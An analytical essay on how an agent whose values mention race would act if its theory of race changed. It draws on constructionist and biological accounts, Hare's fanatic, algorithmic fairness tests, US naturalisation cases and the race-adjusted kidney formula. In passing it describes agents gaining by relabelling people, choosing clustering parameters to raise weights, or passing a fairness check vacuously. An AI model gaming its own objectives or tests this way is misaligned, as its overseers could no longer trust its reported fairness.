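Some versions of constructionism do not reward the agent for moving people. Haslanger's definition makes race relative to a context, so an agent that uses the context of Cara's own country would give her 0.2 wherever she lived. It could still gain by persuading that country to count her as an A. To remove this incentive too, it would have to use the country's classification from a particular date, which is a way of freezing the value. The agent would then have no weights for people born into categories that the country introduced later.

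It is also unclear why anyone would have an intrinsic preference for a race in Haslanger's sense. If A is the privileged race, the agent gives extra weight to people because they belong to the group that society already treats better. An agent that favoured the subordinate race would give extra weight to people whom others treat worse. That is more like a concern about injustice and would be easier to defend. But if the agent's real concern is injustice, its preference is extrinsic.

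### If races are biological groups

An agent that accepts Spencer's theory could weight people by their membership shares. Cara's weight would then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a dose for her would be worth 6.8, less than one for Ada and more than one for Ben. The dose would be worth the same on either side of the border, so the agent would gain nothing by moving her.

The agent could go by the largest share instead of averaging. Cara would then count as an A and have a weight of 1, but a new estimate that put her share in that cluster at 0.49 would reduce her weight to 0.2. If B is the lower-status race, a rule of hypodescent would count her as a B and give her a weight of 0.2 under either estimate.

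Cara's shares depend on the sample and on K, so her weight can change while she and her DNA stay the same. Suppose geneticists add more people from the region where her ancestors lived, and the program now gives her shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Her weight falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Or suppose they keep the original sample but raise K from 2 to 3, and her shares become 0.5 in A's cluster, 0.2 in B's and 0.3 in a new one. The agent has no weight for the new cluster. If it uses 1, Cara's weight is 0.84, and if it uses 0, her weight is 0.54. An agent that ran the program itself would also have a new way to gain by relabelling people, since it could choose the sample and K that gave the happiest people the highest weights.

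Biological realism can also change the weight an agent gives to people whose race it had not doubted. Imagine an American agent that gives white people a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.2, and by "white" means the census category. It can pay for a clinic in Ohio that would raise the welfare of 30 white patients by 10 each, or one in Lahore that would do the same for 100 Pakistanis. The agent values the Ohio clinic at 300 and the Lahore clinic at 200, so it chooses Ohio. Then it reads Spencer and accepts his conclusion that South Asians without other ancestry are white. It now values the Lahore clinic at 1,000 and chooses that one instead.

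The agent now favours most South Asians, although it never meant to. For the same reason, an agent that disfavoured Asians would no longer disfavour most Indians.

If a genetic account of race counts different people as white than an agent expected, the agent could accept this as a correction of its beliefs about who is white. But if it objects that it didn't mean these people, it concedes that it never cared about genetic populations. It was probably relying on how Americans recognise white people, and a constructionist theory would describe that value better.

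### The Nazi who learns that he is of Jewish descent

A discovery about one's own race is a good test of whether a preference is intrinsic. The British philosopher R. M. Hare considered a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and then learns that he is of Jewish descent. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare looks for arguments against people who trample on the interests of others in pursuit of an ideal.

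Hare thought that when you say someone ought to do something, you are prescribing it for every similar case, including those in which you would be the one to suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a man who wants his debtor imprisoned but owes money himself. If he says he ought to do it, he commits himself to a principle under which his own creditor ought to imprison him. Most people in his position would take back the "ought". Hare argued that the same reasoning applies to a creditor with no debts, since he would have to agree to be imprisoned if he were in his debtor's situation.

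The Nazi who discovers that he is Jewish does not face an ontological crisis, because he still believes in races and has only corrected a fact about himself. With the weights in the example, his own weight would fall from 1 to 0.2, and he should now give the medicine to Ada instead of taking it. (A real Nazi's weight for Jews would be negative, which makes the test harsher.) If he accepts that he should die with the others, he has an intrinsic preference about the races themselves. If he changes sides, he favoured his own race, whichever that was, which may be closer to the family feeling to which Appiah compares intrinsic racism. If he decides that nobody should be killed for their race, his old view probably depended on expecting to be safe. The Hungarian far-right politician Csanad Szegedi faced a similar choice. *When an Anti-Semite Discovers He's a Jew* (Hudgins, 2013) reports that he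 discovered his mother's parents were Jewish survivors of the Holocaust.

In 1963 Hare allowed that a fanatic could pass the test, because someone committed enough to an ideal might disregard his own interests and sincerely prescribe his own death. Hare later tried to close this gap by treating an ideal as one more preference, whose moral weight depends on how many people's preferences it would satisfy and how strong those preferences are. He also argued that to imagine yourself in another person's position, you have to give their preferences the weight you would give your own. A Nazi who did this for every Jew in Europe would find that their wish to live far outweighed his wish to be rid of them.

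*Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, rejects that last step. What I would want if I were in some situation can differ from what I now want to happen in that situation. The fanatic can admit that he would want to live if he were Jewish, and still want nobody to respect that wish. In a more sympathetic example, the author imagines having racist preferences and doesn't want anyone to satisfy them. He would prefer his racist counterpart to meet a greater variety of people and change his mind.

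Hare knew that the two kinds of wanting were different, but he thought that anyone who imagined another person's preferences fully enough would come to share them. The example of the racist counterpart is good evidence against this, because it seems possible to understand exactly what it would be like to have a preference and still oppose it.

A reader of the post asks what Hare's theory would imply for a small ethnic group in a large racist community. Suppose 1,000 residents each want a family of four to leave town because of its race, with a strength of 1, and each family member wants to stay, with a strength of 100. If all preferences count, the family loses by 1,000 to 400. Hare could protect the family by counting only what people want for their own lives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he left which preferences to include as "unfinished business". It adds that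 such restrictions are awkward for Hare, who hoped to derive his theory from the logic of moral words alone.

Hare's test may therefore work on people who assumed they would always be on the favoured side, but it fails against a consistent fanatic, who is willing to apply his principle to anyone, including himself. A new view of race might affect him more, because he has to know who belongs to the Jewish race, and the three views disagree about what he has discovered. If eliminativism is true, he has learned only that other people assigned his ancestors to a race. On Ásta's account, his race depends on how people treat him, so he could avoid becoming a Jew by burning the documents before anyone else saw them. On Spencer's theory, the discovery makes no difference to his race, because European Jews and other Europeans belong to the same one of the five populations. To keep his principle, the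 fanatic would have to choose a meaning for it, and some of the available meanings would give him no reason to kill anyone.

### Wanting a race to continue

An agent that wants race A to survive might score an outcome 1 if the race still has members in two hundred years and 0 if it does not. If there are no races, every outcome scores 0. Choosing a default of 1 would not help this agent, as it could the agent with weights, because every outcome would still score the same. So the argument about nihilism applies much better to this agent than to the agent with weights. If it is 99% sure that there are no races, its choices still depend on the other 1%, at least until it has some other goal to consider.

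The agent might decide that it only wants the group to survive, whether or not the group is a race. But Korman gives an argument that there may be no group either. A group that can last for two hundred years must be able to gain and lose members, so it is more than a list of the people now in it. Some descriptions, such as Korman's example of Bulgarians whose second toe is longer than their big toe, don't seem to pick out any such group. If white people form a group and these Bulgarians do not, something must explain the difference. Racial essences would explain it, but they don't exist. A certain skin colour and Eurasian ancestry do not seem much more significant than a certain toe length and Bulgarian ancestry.

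Korman thinks the argument can be resisted. Someone could accept that the long-toed Bulgarians are a group, or could say that social treatment creates groups, and that white people have received such treatment for being white while the Bulgarians have not received it for their toes.

On Haslanger's account, a race exists only as long as the social hierarchy that defines it, so an agent that wants to preserve a race has a reason to preserve the hierarchy. Suppose race A has a 90% chance of lasting two hundred years if discrimination continues and a 10% chance if it is reformed. The agent's expected score is 0.9 without the reform and 0.1 with it, so the agent will oppose the reform. This holds even if A is the subordinate race, in which case the agent will be working to keep A's members in a worse position.

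The agent can avoid this conclusion if race A, like the Irish, can stop being a race and still exist as a group. An agent that wanted only the group to continue could then support the reform. But Korman also describes a view on which social treatment creates the group, and its members' ancestry and looks only make it a race. On that view, the group would stop existing when the racial treatment ended. If Jeffers is right that shared ways of life can sustain a race without a hierarchy, the agent could more attractively support the schools, churches and festivals that keep those ways of life going.

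Wanting a race to survive can also differ from weighting individuals by race. If people can still be Black or Asian after the group has ceased to exist, as Korman suggested about the babies on the island, an agent that wanted the race to survive would have failed, while an agent that weighted people by race would still give them the same weight.

For a biological realist, the main threat to a race is intermarriage. Suppose 10% of the parents of each new generation of race A come from outside the race, and all the children count as members. After eight generations, or about two hundred years, about 43% (0.9⁸) of the race's ancestry would come from today's members. If the agent thinks race A survives only if this figure is at least 50%, it has to keep the share of outside parents below about 8%. On this view, it would have a reason to discourage marriages between the races, but not to keep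 one race above another.

Biological realists also disagree about whether a race could survive the loss of its distinctive looks. Korman discusses another of Glasgow's thought experiments, in which scientists put a chemical in the world's water that makes everybody look exactly like the Dalai Lama. For a few generations, language and dress still lead people to have children within the old populations. Glasgow thinks there would then be no races. Hardimon's definition implies the same, because it requires races to look different. Spencer's does not require this, so on his theory race A would continue. An agent that wanted race A to survive would try to keep the chemical out of the water if it agreed with Hardimon, but would have no reason to if it agreed with Spencer.

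The actions that each kind of value would favour are as follows:

| Value | Eliminativism | Social constructionism | Biological realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic preference | Judge people by evidence about the trait; the old explanation for a racial difference is gone | Judge people by evidence about the trait, or change the conditions that produce the difference | Judge people by evidence about the trait; ancestry clusters alone provide none |
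| Intrinsic preference | Treat everyone equally with a default of 1; with a default of 0, neglect everyone but keep the 5 to 1 ratio if any doubt remains | Give Cara 0.2 or 1 depending on the place, and gain by changing labels | Give Cara about 0.68, depending on K and the sample, and perhaps favour people whom the agent never had in mind |
| Survival of a race | Nothing to preserve, but any remaining belief in races decides what to do | Preserve the hierarchy on Haslanger's account, or a shared culture on Jeffers's | Discourage intermarriage and, on Hardimon's account, preserve distinctive looks |

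## What an agent told to treat races equally would do under each view

If a bank tells an agent to treat races equally when deciding loan applications, the agent needs some idea of what races are before it can tell what would count as unequal treatment. This is true even though the instruction sounds safer than a preference for one race.

Algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions are fair, offers several definitions. Let d be the decision, r and s any two races, and x everything else in the application. Three common forms of equal treatment are:

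1. The decision ignores race: d(x, r) = d(x, s).
2. Approval rates match across races: P(approved | r) = P(approved | s).
3. The decision would be the same had the person been of another race: d(xᵣ, r) = d(xₛ, s), where xᵣ is what the application would have contained if the person had been of race r.

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) gives the usual names of the first two tests, fairness through unawareness and demographic parity. Researchers call the third counterfactual fairness. A program that looks only at postcodes passes the first test. It fails the second if it rejects applicants from the districts where most black applicants live, and it probably also fails the third if they live there because of their race.

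### Ignoring race

If there are no races, nothing the agent does can treat races unequally. It could refuse everyone who ticked "Black" on the form and still follow its instruction, because on this view the tick doesn't record a race.

Facebook once made a similar defence. It let advertisers choose their audience by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages people engaged with, and insisted that affinity was not race. Benthall and Haynes report that the news organisation ProPublica found advertisers could use the feature to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian people from housing adverts, which is illegal in the United States. Facebook withdrew the feature, but researchers found other ways to discriminate on the platform.

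Under Spencer's biological theory, the agent must ignore which of the five populations an applicant belongs to. It may still use postcodes and surnames, because they only correlate with race.

Constructionists disagree about how much the agent must ignore. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "thin" constructionists, who think that only appearance and ancestry determine someone's race, from "thick" ones, who include social facts such as housing and employment. If living in a certain district is part of what makes someone Black, an agent that uses postcodes isn't ignoring race. *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (Hu, 2024) argues that we can use a constructivist theory to determine when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. But on a very thick theory,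 the agent might have to ignore income and employment too, which would leave it little information for judging a loan application.

Leaving race out of a calculation can also commit the agent to a view about why races differ. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) examines the switch from separate lung-function equations for each race to a single averaged one. In data from a US health survey, using the averaged equation is equivalent to assuming that social conditions caused 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and white people.

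### Matching approval rates

The second form needs groups to compare. If the agent's list of races is empty, it has no rates to compare, and the result of its test may depend on a programming convention. In many languages, a check that every item on a list meets a condition returns "true" when the list is empty, so an agent using such a check would pass its own test whatever it decided.

An agent that does believe in races has to choose a grouping. Suppose 100 East Asians, 100 South Asians and 100 Europeans apply, and the agent approves 60, 40 and 50 of them. The US census counts East and South Asians together, while the clusters at K = 5 put South Asians with Europeans. FairFace, a program that guesses race from photographs, has a third scheme. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) lists its four categories as White, Black, Asian and Indian. If we assume that it would class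 the South Asian applicants as Indian, the same 150 approvals give these results:

| Grouping | Approval rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| US census | Asian 50%, white 50% | None |
| K = 5 | East Asian 60%, Caucasian 45% | 15 points |
| FairFace | Asian 60%, Indian 40%, white 50% | 20 points |

An agent that uses the census categories will change nothing. One that uses the clusters might approve ten fewer East Asians and ten more Europeans, which brings the approval rate in both clusters to 50%. But the rates by census category would then be 45% for Asians and 60% for whites, so an auditor who used the census would say the agent had introduced discrimination.

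The agent can pass both tests only by approving all three groups at the same rate. If e, s and w are the rates for East Asians, South Asians and Europeans, the census test requires w = (e + s)/2 and the cluster test requires e = (s + w)/2. Together these give e = s = w, which also holds if the groups differ in size. An agent that is unsure which grouping is right could therefore satisfy both, but only by following a stricter rule than either. Each further grouping can add another constraint, for example if South Asians were divided.

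Computer scientists call it fairness gerrymandering when a system looks fair for the groups on a list but treats some subgroup badly. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) found that averages for a single Asian category hid large gaps between Asian subgroups in introductory physics courses. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, still puts 6,673 people in one Asian group to test income predictions.

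Even with an agreed list of races, the agent needs to know who belongs to each. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and the program's maker disputed the analysis. The racial labels came from a county sheriff's office. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of ProPublica's reporters how the office had assigned the labels, and he didn't know.

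For a constructionist, the agent's decision may change how people are racially classified. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner in which Americans who lost status, for example by going to prison, became more likely to be classified as "darker" in survey responses, while those who gained status became more likely to be classified as "lighter". Critics attribute the result to measurement error. Suppose the result is right, and the agent approves 50 of 100 applicants from race A and 50 of 100 from race B. If ten of the approved applicants from race B are later classified as A, the records will show approval rates of 55% for A (60 out of 110) and 44% for B (40 out of 90), although the agent treated the groups alike. To avoid this, the agent should record everyone's race before it decides.

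The agent may not need to put each person in one group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that uses surname and location to estimate the probability that someone belongs to each of six federal categories. A simple way to use such estimates is to count the approval of someone with a 0.6 probability of being an A as 0.6 of an approval for A. An agent that accepts ancestry clusters could do the same arithmetic with Cara's shares of 0.6 and 0.4, although these describe mixed ancestry, not uncertainty about her group. It could also drop the groups and require that approval not vary with ancestry share. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) develops tools for continuous attributes like this one.

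### Had she been of another race

Under the third form, the agent asks what would have happened to Ada if she had been of another race. For an eliminativist, this is a question about a world in which people have races, and the answer may have little bearing on loans in ours. For a biological realist, Ada would need different ancestors to be of another race, and it is doubtful that a woman with different ancestors would be Ada.

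The agent could change only the entry for race on Ada's application, but then the third form becomes the first. To keep the two forms separate, it must work out what else would have been different if Ada were white. If she lives in a poor district because landlords elsewhere turned her family away, a white Ada might have had a better postcode.

If race is a social position, it is hard to say which things are part of that position and which are its effects. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this objection for sex. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to competitive departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a diagram in which sex affects admission directly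 and through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, he holds the department fixed.

This method assumes modularity, meaning we could change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this assumption to treating Sunday Mass as a separate effect of being Catholic. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and we couldn't expect its other effects to stay the same. Similarly, they think the tendency for more men than women to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society, not an outside effect of a bodily trait.

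They also give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. Earlobes would acquire one if people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it. A test that strips away such patterns to find the effect of sex "on its own" would therefore remove what makes sex discrimination especially wrong.

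The same argument applies to race. If the agent changes Jamal's race to white but keeps his name and his degree from Howard, a historically Black university, it has described an unusual white man, not the white counterpart of a typical Black applicant. The test still has some value, since a bank that rejects Jamal and accepts the unusual white man has surely done something wrong. But a bank could treat the two alike and still treat most Black applicants badly.

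Mossé and colleagues reply that race and the things that make it up belong in separate causal models. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was red or because it was crimson, and we don't need to make the object not red while keeping it crimson. Likewise, changing someone's race means changing some of the facts that constitute it, such as their name or education. In one experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and otherwise similar résumés. On this account, the experiment can reveal an effect of race itself.

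The reply works best when every way of changing the lower-level facts has the same effect, just as every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. Mossé and colleagues accept that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" might affect an employer differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard". Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each change, and Mossé and colleagues regard that as partly a moral question.

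Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, avoids asking what Ada would have been like. He asks how the same decision-maker would respond to two different people, one Black and one white, and argues that we can choose how alike to make them. Suppose the agent approves 80% of applicants from rich districts and 40% from poor ones, whatever their race. Three quarters of white applicants live in rich districts, and three quarters of Black applicants in poor ones. If we compare people from the same district, race has no effect. If we let district vary as it really does, the approval rates are:

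White: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

Black: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

Leavitt counts both results, zero and 20 points, as causal effects of race. When he reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, he found that Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates under the second kind of comparison but not under the first. The agent could also mix the two, holding income fixed because it affects whether people can repay, and letting district vary. This gives the bank a usable rule, but somebody must decide which differences justify a refusal, and a theory of race isn't enough to decide that.

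### Groups without racial names

Benthall and Haynes argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, while one that uses racial statistics helps to entrench the categories. To pursue equality without using racial categories, they proposed that a program identify segregated groups itself.

The program would start with data on each person's appearance, class and national origin, and add it up by neighbourhood. Principal component analysis would then find the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods. Each person would get a score on that combination, and a cut-off would divide people into groups, whose approval rates the agent could compare. An eliminativist could use this rule unchanged, because it never mentions race. But Benthall and Haynes had not tested the design, and they acknowledged that its groups might not match the ones that suffer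 racial inequality.

Hanna and colleagues objected that race still has power in society, so replacing it with something similar avoids the problem. Groups based on housing might not help much in studying policing or schools, and people would probably interpret them as races anyway, as many customers of ancestry tests do with their results. They recommended choosing a measure of race to suit the question. A study of racial profiling could use how strangers see someone, while a study of disease rates could use the box a person ticks. They also wanted researchers to collect several measures where possible and explain their choices.

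More recent papers repeat the warning but don't agree on what should replace the categories. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) cites Benthall and Haynes on how racial categories can embed historical bias, while audits such as *Same Model, Different People* still use the census groups. Researchers have also tried to design tests that address the criticism of the third form. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares a person who complains of discrimination with people who resemble her as she would have been in another group, instead of people who resemble her as she is.

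### Taken to belong to a race

An eliminativist could instead restate the bank's instruction as "Treat nobody worse because you take them to belong to a race." Like Singh and Wodak's account, this version depends on the discriminator's attitudes, not the victim's race. The agent can follow the rule whether or not races exist, so changing its view of race would not undermine the rule.

The restated rule protects people whose race the discriminator gets wrong, whom some US courts have refused to protect. It also handles some cases better than the third form does. Singh and Wodak imagine Mary, a Black Mormon who became a Mormon partly because she is Black. An employer who doesn't know her race rejects her because he dislikes Mormons. If she were not Black, she might not have become a Mormon and might have got the job, so under the third form this would count as unequal treatment by race. Under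 the restated rule it would not, which seems right because the employer's prejudice was religious.

The instruction to treat races equally may be harder to apply than it looks. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which low-status clothing could lead people to see a light-skinned person as Black. If a clerk refuses a shabbily dressed applicant, he may have reacted to the clothes, to the race they suggested, or to both. Mossé and colleagues make a related objection to replacing race with perceived race in causal models. They argue that perceptions of race are also hard to separate from perceptions of names and education.

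The restated rule's larger gap is that it misses harm nobody intends. Singh and Wodak describe a college sports body whose policy favours swimmers, who are mostly white, over basketball players, who are mostly Black. The body could have adopted this policy without anyone thinking about race. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) describes sorting students into exam halls by surname, which can separate them by race because some initials are more common in some groups. The halls in that example were equally good, but if one had been dark and noisy, the students in it would have had a complaint that the restated rule doesn't cover.

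Automated decisions often fall into this gap. A program that rejects applicants from certain postcodes need not represent anyone as belonging to a race, so it can refuse most Black applicants without breaking the rule, as long as its designers didn't choose the postcodes to exclude them. The bank also can't use the rule to judge whether approving 60 East Asians and 40 South Asians is acceptable without knowing why the agent did it.

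The bank could add a second rule that approval rates must match across racialised groups, which an eliminativist such as Hochman could accept. The bank would then have to list those groups and decide whether to list South Asians separately.

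## How courts, clinics and individuals have handled the change

American judges had to decide which race immigrants belonged to because, from 1790, US law let immigrants become citizens only if they were "free white persons". In 1870, Congress added people of African birth or descent. In effect, the law excluded everyone else by default, including anyone a judge couldn't place in either group.

Judges, doctors and private individuals whose rules or values mentioned race have all encountered new accounts of what races are. They could drop the old value, attach it to a successor concept, use its predictions to map it to the new account, return to earlier feelings, or keep the old classification fixed. People have used most of these approaches in practice.

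### "White" and "Caucasian"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Takao Ozawa v. United States* (1922) concerned a man born in Japan who had lived in the United States and Hawaii for twenty years. He had graduated from high school in Berkeley and studied at the University of California for nearly three years, and his family spoke English at home. Nobody disputed that his character and education made him fit for citizenship. The law worked like an intrinsic preference, since no evidence about Ozawa himself could change how it treated him.

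Ozawa's lawyers argued that in 1790 "white" had meant "not black", which would include the Japanese. The government replied that the lawmakers of 1790 had meant men of their own kind from Europe, and had probably never seen anyone from Japan. Both sides wanted to apply the classification as it stood in 1790, but they reached opposite conclusions because a fixed classification gives little guidance about people its makers never considered.

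Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, dealt with this by requiring a judge to be able to say that the lawmakers would have changed the wording to include the Japanese if somebody had raised the matter. It was not enough that the lawmakers had overlooked them. Yudkowsky asks a similar counterfactual question about what you would have valued if you had always known the truth, but Sutherland put the burden of proof on the people left out.

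Sutherland did not want to go by skin colour. In a passage quoted in The Asian American Education Project's *Ozawa and Thind*, he wrote that a colour test would produce "a confused overlapping of races" with no practical line between them, which is a fair description of a cline. He held instead that "white person" meant a member of the Caucasian race. This seems to give the everyday term a scientific basis, because scientists of the time used the category "Caucasian". But Sutherland left himself room to depart from the scientific definition. He referred to what was "popularly known" as the Caucasian race, and said there was a zone of doubtful cases between the clear ones on either side, and that judges would have to decide these as they arose.

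The Court ruled that Ozawa was clearly not Caucasian and could not become a citizen, though his case might have seemed doubtful. His lawyers had told the Court that the main Japanese groups had Caucasian roots. *Ozawa v. United States, Japanese Immigration, and William Elliot Griffis* (2024) describes how Griffis, a prominent American authority on Japan, argued for decades that the Japanese were white, and how his work played a part in the case.

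### The Court refuses the science

Three months later, the same justice wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923). Thind was born in Amritsar, in the Punjab, and a federal court in Oregon had already granted him citizenship. His lawyers argued that he was white because "white" meant "Caucasian" and he was Caucasian. They cited Blumenbach's division of humanity into five races and writers who placed the people of northern India in the Caucasian one. They added that caste rules had limited mixing with other groups.

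Sutherland rejected the argument for several reasons:

- The statute used the words "white persons", which belonged to ordinary speech, and its authors had probably never heard the word "Caucasian".
- The experts disagreed. Blumenbach counted five races, Keane four and Deniker twenty-nine, probably because human varieties "run into one another by insensible degrees".
- Keane's Caucasian race included some Polynesians and some dark-skinned Africans, which would astonish the average white American.
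- A race had to consist of living people who resembled one another, not people who merely shared a remote ancestor.

An eliminativist could use the second reason to argue that there are no races, and so no white people for the statute to favour. Sutherland concluded only that scientists should not decide who was white. He kept the popular category, although he admitted it was not clearly defined either.

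The hypothetical American agent that read Quayshawn Spencer began to favour a clinic in Lahore, about fifty kilometres from Amritsar. The justices faced much the same conclusion about much the same people, and replied in effect that they had never meant to include them. This suggests that scientific races had mattered to the justices in Ozawa's case only because the science seemed to agree with popular opinion.

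The ruling in Thind's case is an example of freezing. The Court froze the method of asking whom ordinary Americans recognised as white, rather than the list of peoples the lawmakers had in mind in 1790. Sutherland wrote that those lawmakers had been thinking of immigrants from the British Isles and north-western Europe, but he also counted later arrivals from eastern and southern Europe as white, including "dark-eyed, swarthy" people from the Mediterranean, because Americans had accepted them as akin to those already there.

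This method can give a new answer whenever popular opinion changes. It resembles the mapping rule, under which an islander's weight depended on what her neighbours called her. It was also partly circular, because the Americans whose opinion Sutherland consulted were mostly people the law already treated as white.

Sutherland had some better evidence of what Congress wanted, and using it would have required no theory of race. The 1873 compilation of the statutes accidentally omitted the words "free white persons", and Congress restored them in 1875. During the debate, both supporters and opponents accepted that restoring them would generally exclude Asians from citizenship. Sutherland said that such a debate could not settle what the statute meant, but that judges should not ignore it.

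Sutherland denied suggesting any "racial superiority or inferiority" and said there was merely a difference, which most Americans instinctively recognised. He predicted that the children of European immigrants would soon lose the marks of their origin, while the American-born children of Indians would keep theirs indefinitely. Because his claim was about looks and acceptance rather than honesty or ability, no discovery about the character of Indians could have answered it.

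### When freezing protects someone

In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the racial classification in use when a civil rights law was passed, so the law covered a man whom the modern classification would have left out. Majid Al-Khazraji, a professor born in Iraq, sued a Pennsylvania college that had denied him tenure. He relied on the law, which dates from just after the Civil War and gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. The college replied that Arabs are Caucasians, so he could not claim racial discrimination by other Caucasians.

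The justices unanimously let him bring his claim. They found that nineteenth-century dictionaries and encyclopedias listed Arabs, Jews, Germans and Swedes, among others, as separate races. They concluded that Congress had meant to protect people from discrimination because of their ancestry or ethnic characteristics. The justices knew that many scientists had come to see racial categories as arbitrary, but that did not affect what Congress had meant by "race" a century earlier.

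Defining a racial category as people understood it at a chosen date can therefore make a value apply to more people or fewer, depending on what people believed then. In this case it suited the law's purpose, because a college can mistreat someone for being an Arab whether or not geneticists would put him in the same cluster as his colleagues.

### DNA tests and affirmative action

More recently, people have used genetics in court to claim a racial status or to attack programmes that depend on one. *The Legal Weaponization of Racialized DNA* (Kahn 2021) begins with a white man in Washington State who used a DNA ancestry test to seek contracts reserved for minority businesses. The test estimated his sub-Saharan African ancestry at 4%. Under the federal rules, officials could ask whether an applicant had long presented himself as a member of the group and whether its community regarded him as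 one. Officials refused the man federal certification, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2018.

The applicant and the officials both kept the category "Black", but the applicant redefined it by descent and the officials mainly by social life. The officials' definition fits the programme's purpose better, because the programme was meant to help people who had faced discrimination, and businesses do not usually discriminate against someone for ancestry that nobody knows about.

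Kahn also describes a conservative federal judge in Texas who argued for dropping the category altogether. The judge cited an anti-racist biologist's work to show that race is not genetic, and concluded that racial categories are arbitrary and cannot justify affirmative action. Hochman's answer that such programmes can target racialised groups applies here too. The judge's conclusion assumes that a category without a genetic basis has no other basis that the law may recognise.

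According to Kahn, opponents of affirmative action had used nearly the opposite premise in the 1990s. In *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that genetic differences could explain racial gaps in IQ scores. After the Supreme Court upheld affirmative action in 2003, some conservatives turned to the idea that race is a social construct. Liberals have made claims that suggest race is genetic. One Democratic state attorney general built a fraud case against a drug company partly on correlations between race and genetic variants that affect how people respond to a drug.

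If the same people had moved from one premise to the other, that would be good evidence that they chose their view of race to suit a policy they already wanted. But Kahn describes political movements, and different members may have sincerely made each argument. Someone might also oppose racial preferences on principle and offer whichever argument a court is likely to accept. In each case, the policy people wanted changed much less than the account of race they gave to support it.

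### The kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well someone's kidneys work from the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product, mostly from muscle, and it builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. The formula that many American laboratories used from 2009 gives the following estimate for a man whose creatinine level C is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre:

eGFR = 141 × (C / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

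The result is in millilitres of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size, and a lower number means worse kidney function. The researchers who developed the formula included the last term because, in their data, Black participants had higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. A common explanation was that Black people had more muscle on average, though the evidence for this was weak.

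The race term in the 2009 CKD-EPI equation raised every Black patient's estimated kidney function by 15.9%, regardless of build or ancestry. A patient with one Black parent got either the full adjustment or none, depending on which race a clerk or doctor recorded.

Doctors used race in this formula as a proxy for something else, as an agent with an extrinsic preference does. They wanted to know how well each patient's kidneys worked, an aim that can be defined without race. They could therefore remove race from the formula without an ontological crisis, but they still had to decide how.

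Some hospitals simply deleted the multiplier, which meant using the formula for non-Black patients on everyone. In 2021 a new formula replaced the old one. Its developers had fitted it to Black and non-Black participants together, without recording race as a factor:

eGFR = 142 × (C / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take two 60-year-old men, one Black and one white, who both have a creatinine level of 3.6. The equations give these estimates:

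| Formula | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 2021 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. Under the 2009 formula, only the white man could start, although the two men's blood tests were identical. Under either alternative, both can start.

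The 2021 formula also puts some patients at a disadvantage. A white man of the same age whose old estimate was 19.5 now gets about 20.9, so his kidneys must get slightly worse before he qualifies. A lower estimate can harm Black patients too, for example by ruling them out as kidney donors or leading a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug. On average, the new formula slightly underestimates the kidney function of Black patients and slightly overestimates that of others. If the groups differ in how creatinine relates to kidney function, any single formula based on creatinine will produce some error of this kind.

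The specialists who recommended the 2021 formula also wanted doctors to make more use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on muscle. An extrinsic agent should likewise replace a rough sign with a better one when it can.

Removing race from the kidney function formula did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. From 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists whom the old formula had delayed and to have their waiting time corrected. Hospitals had stopped using race to estimate kidney function, but they still needed to know which patients the old formula had classified as Black to make these corrections.

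### White nationalists and their ancestry tests

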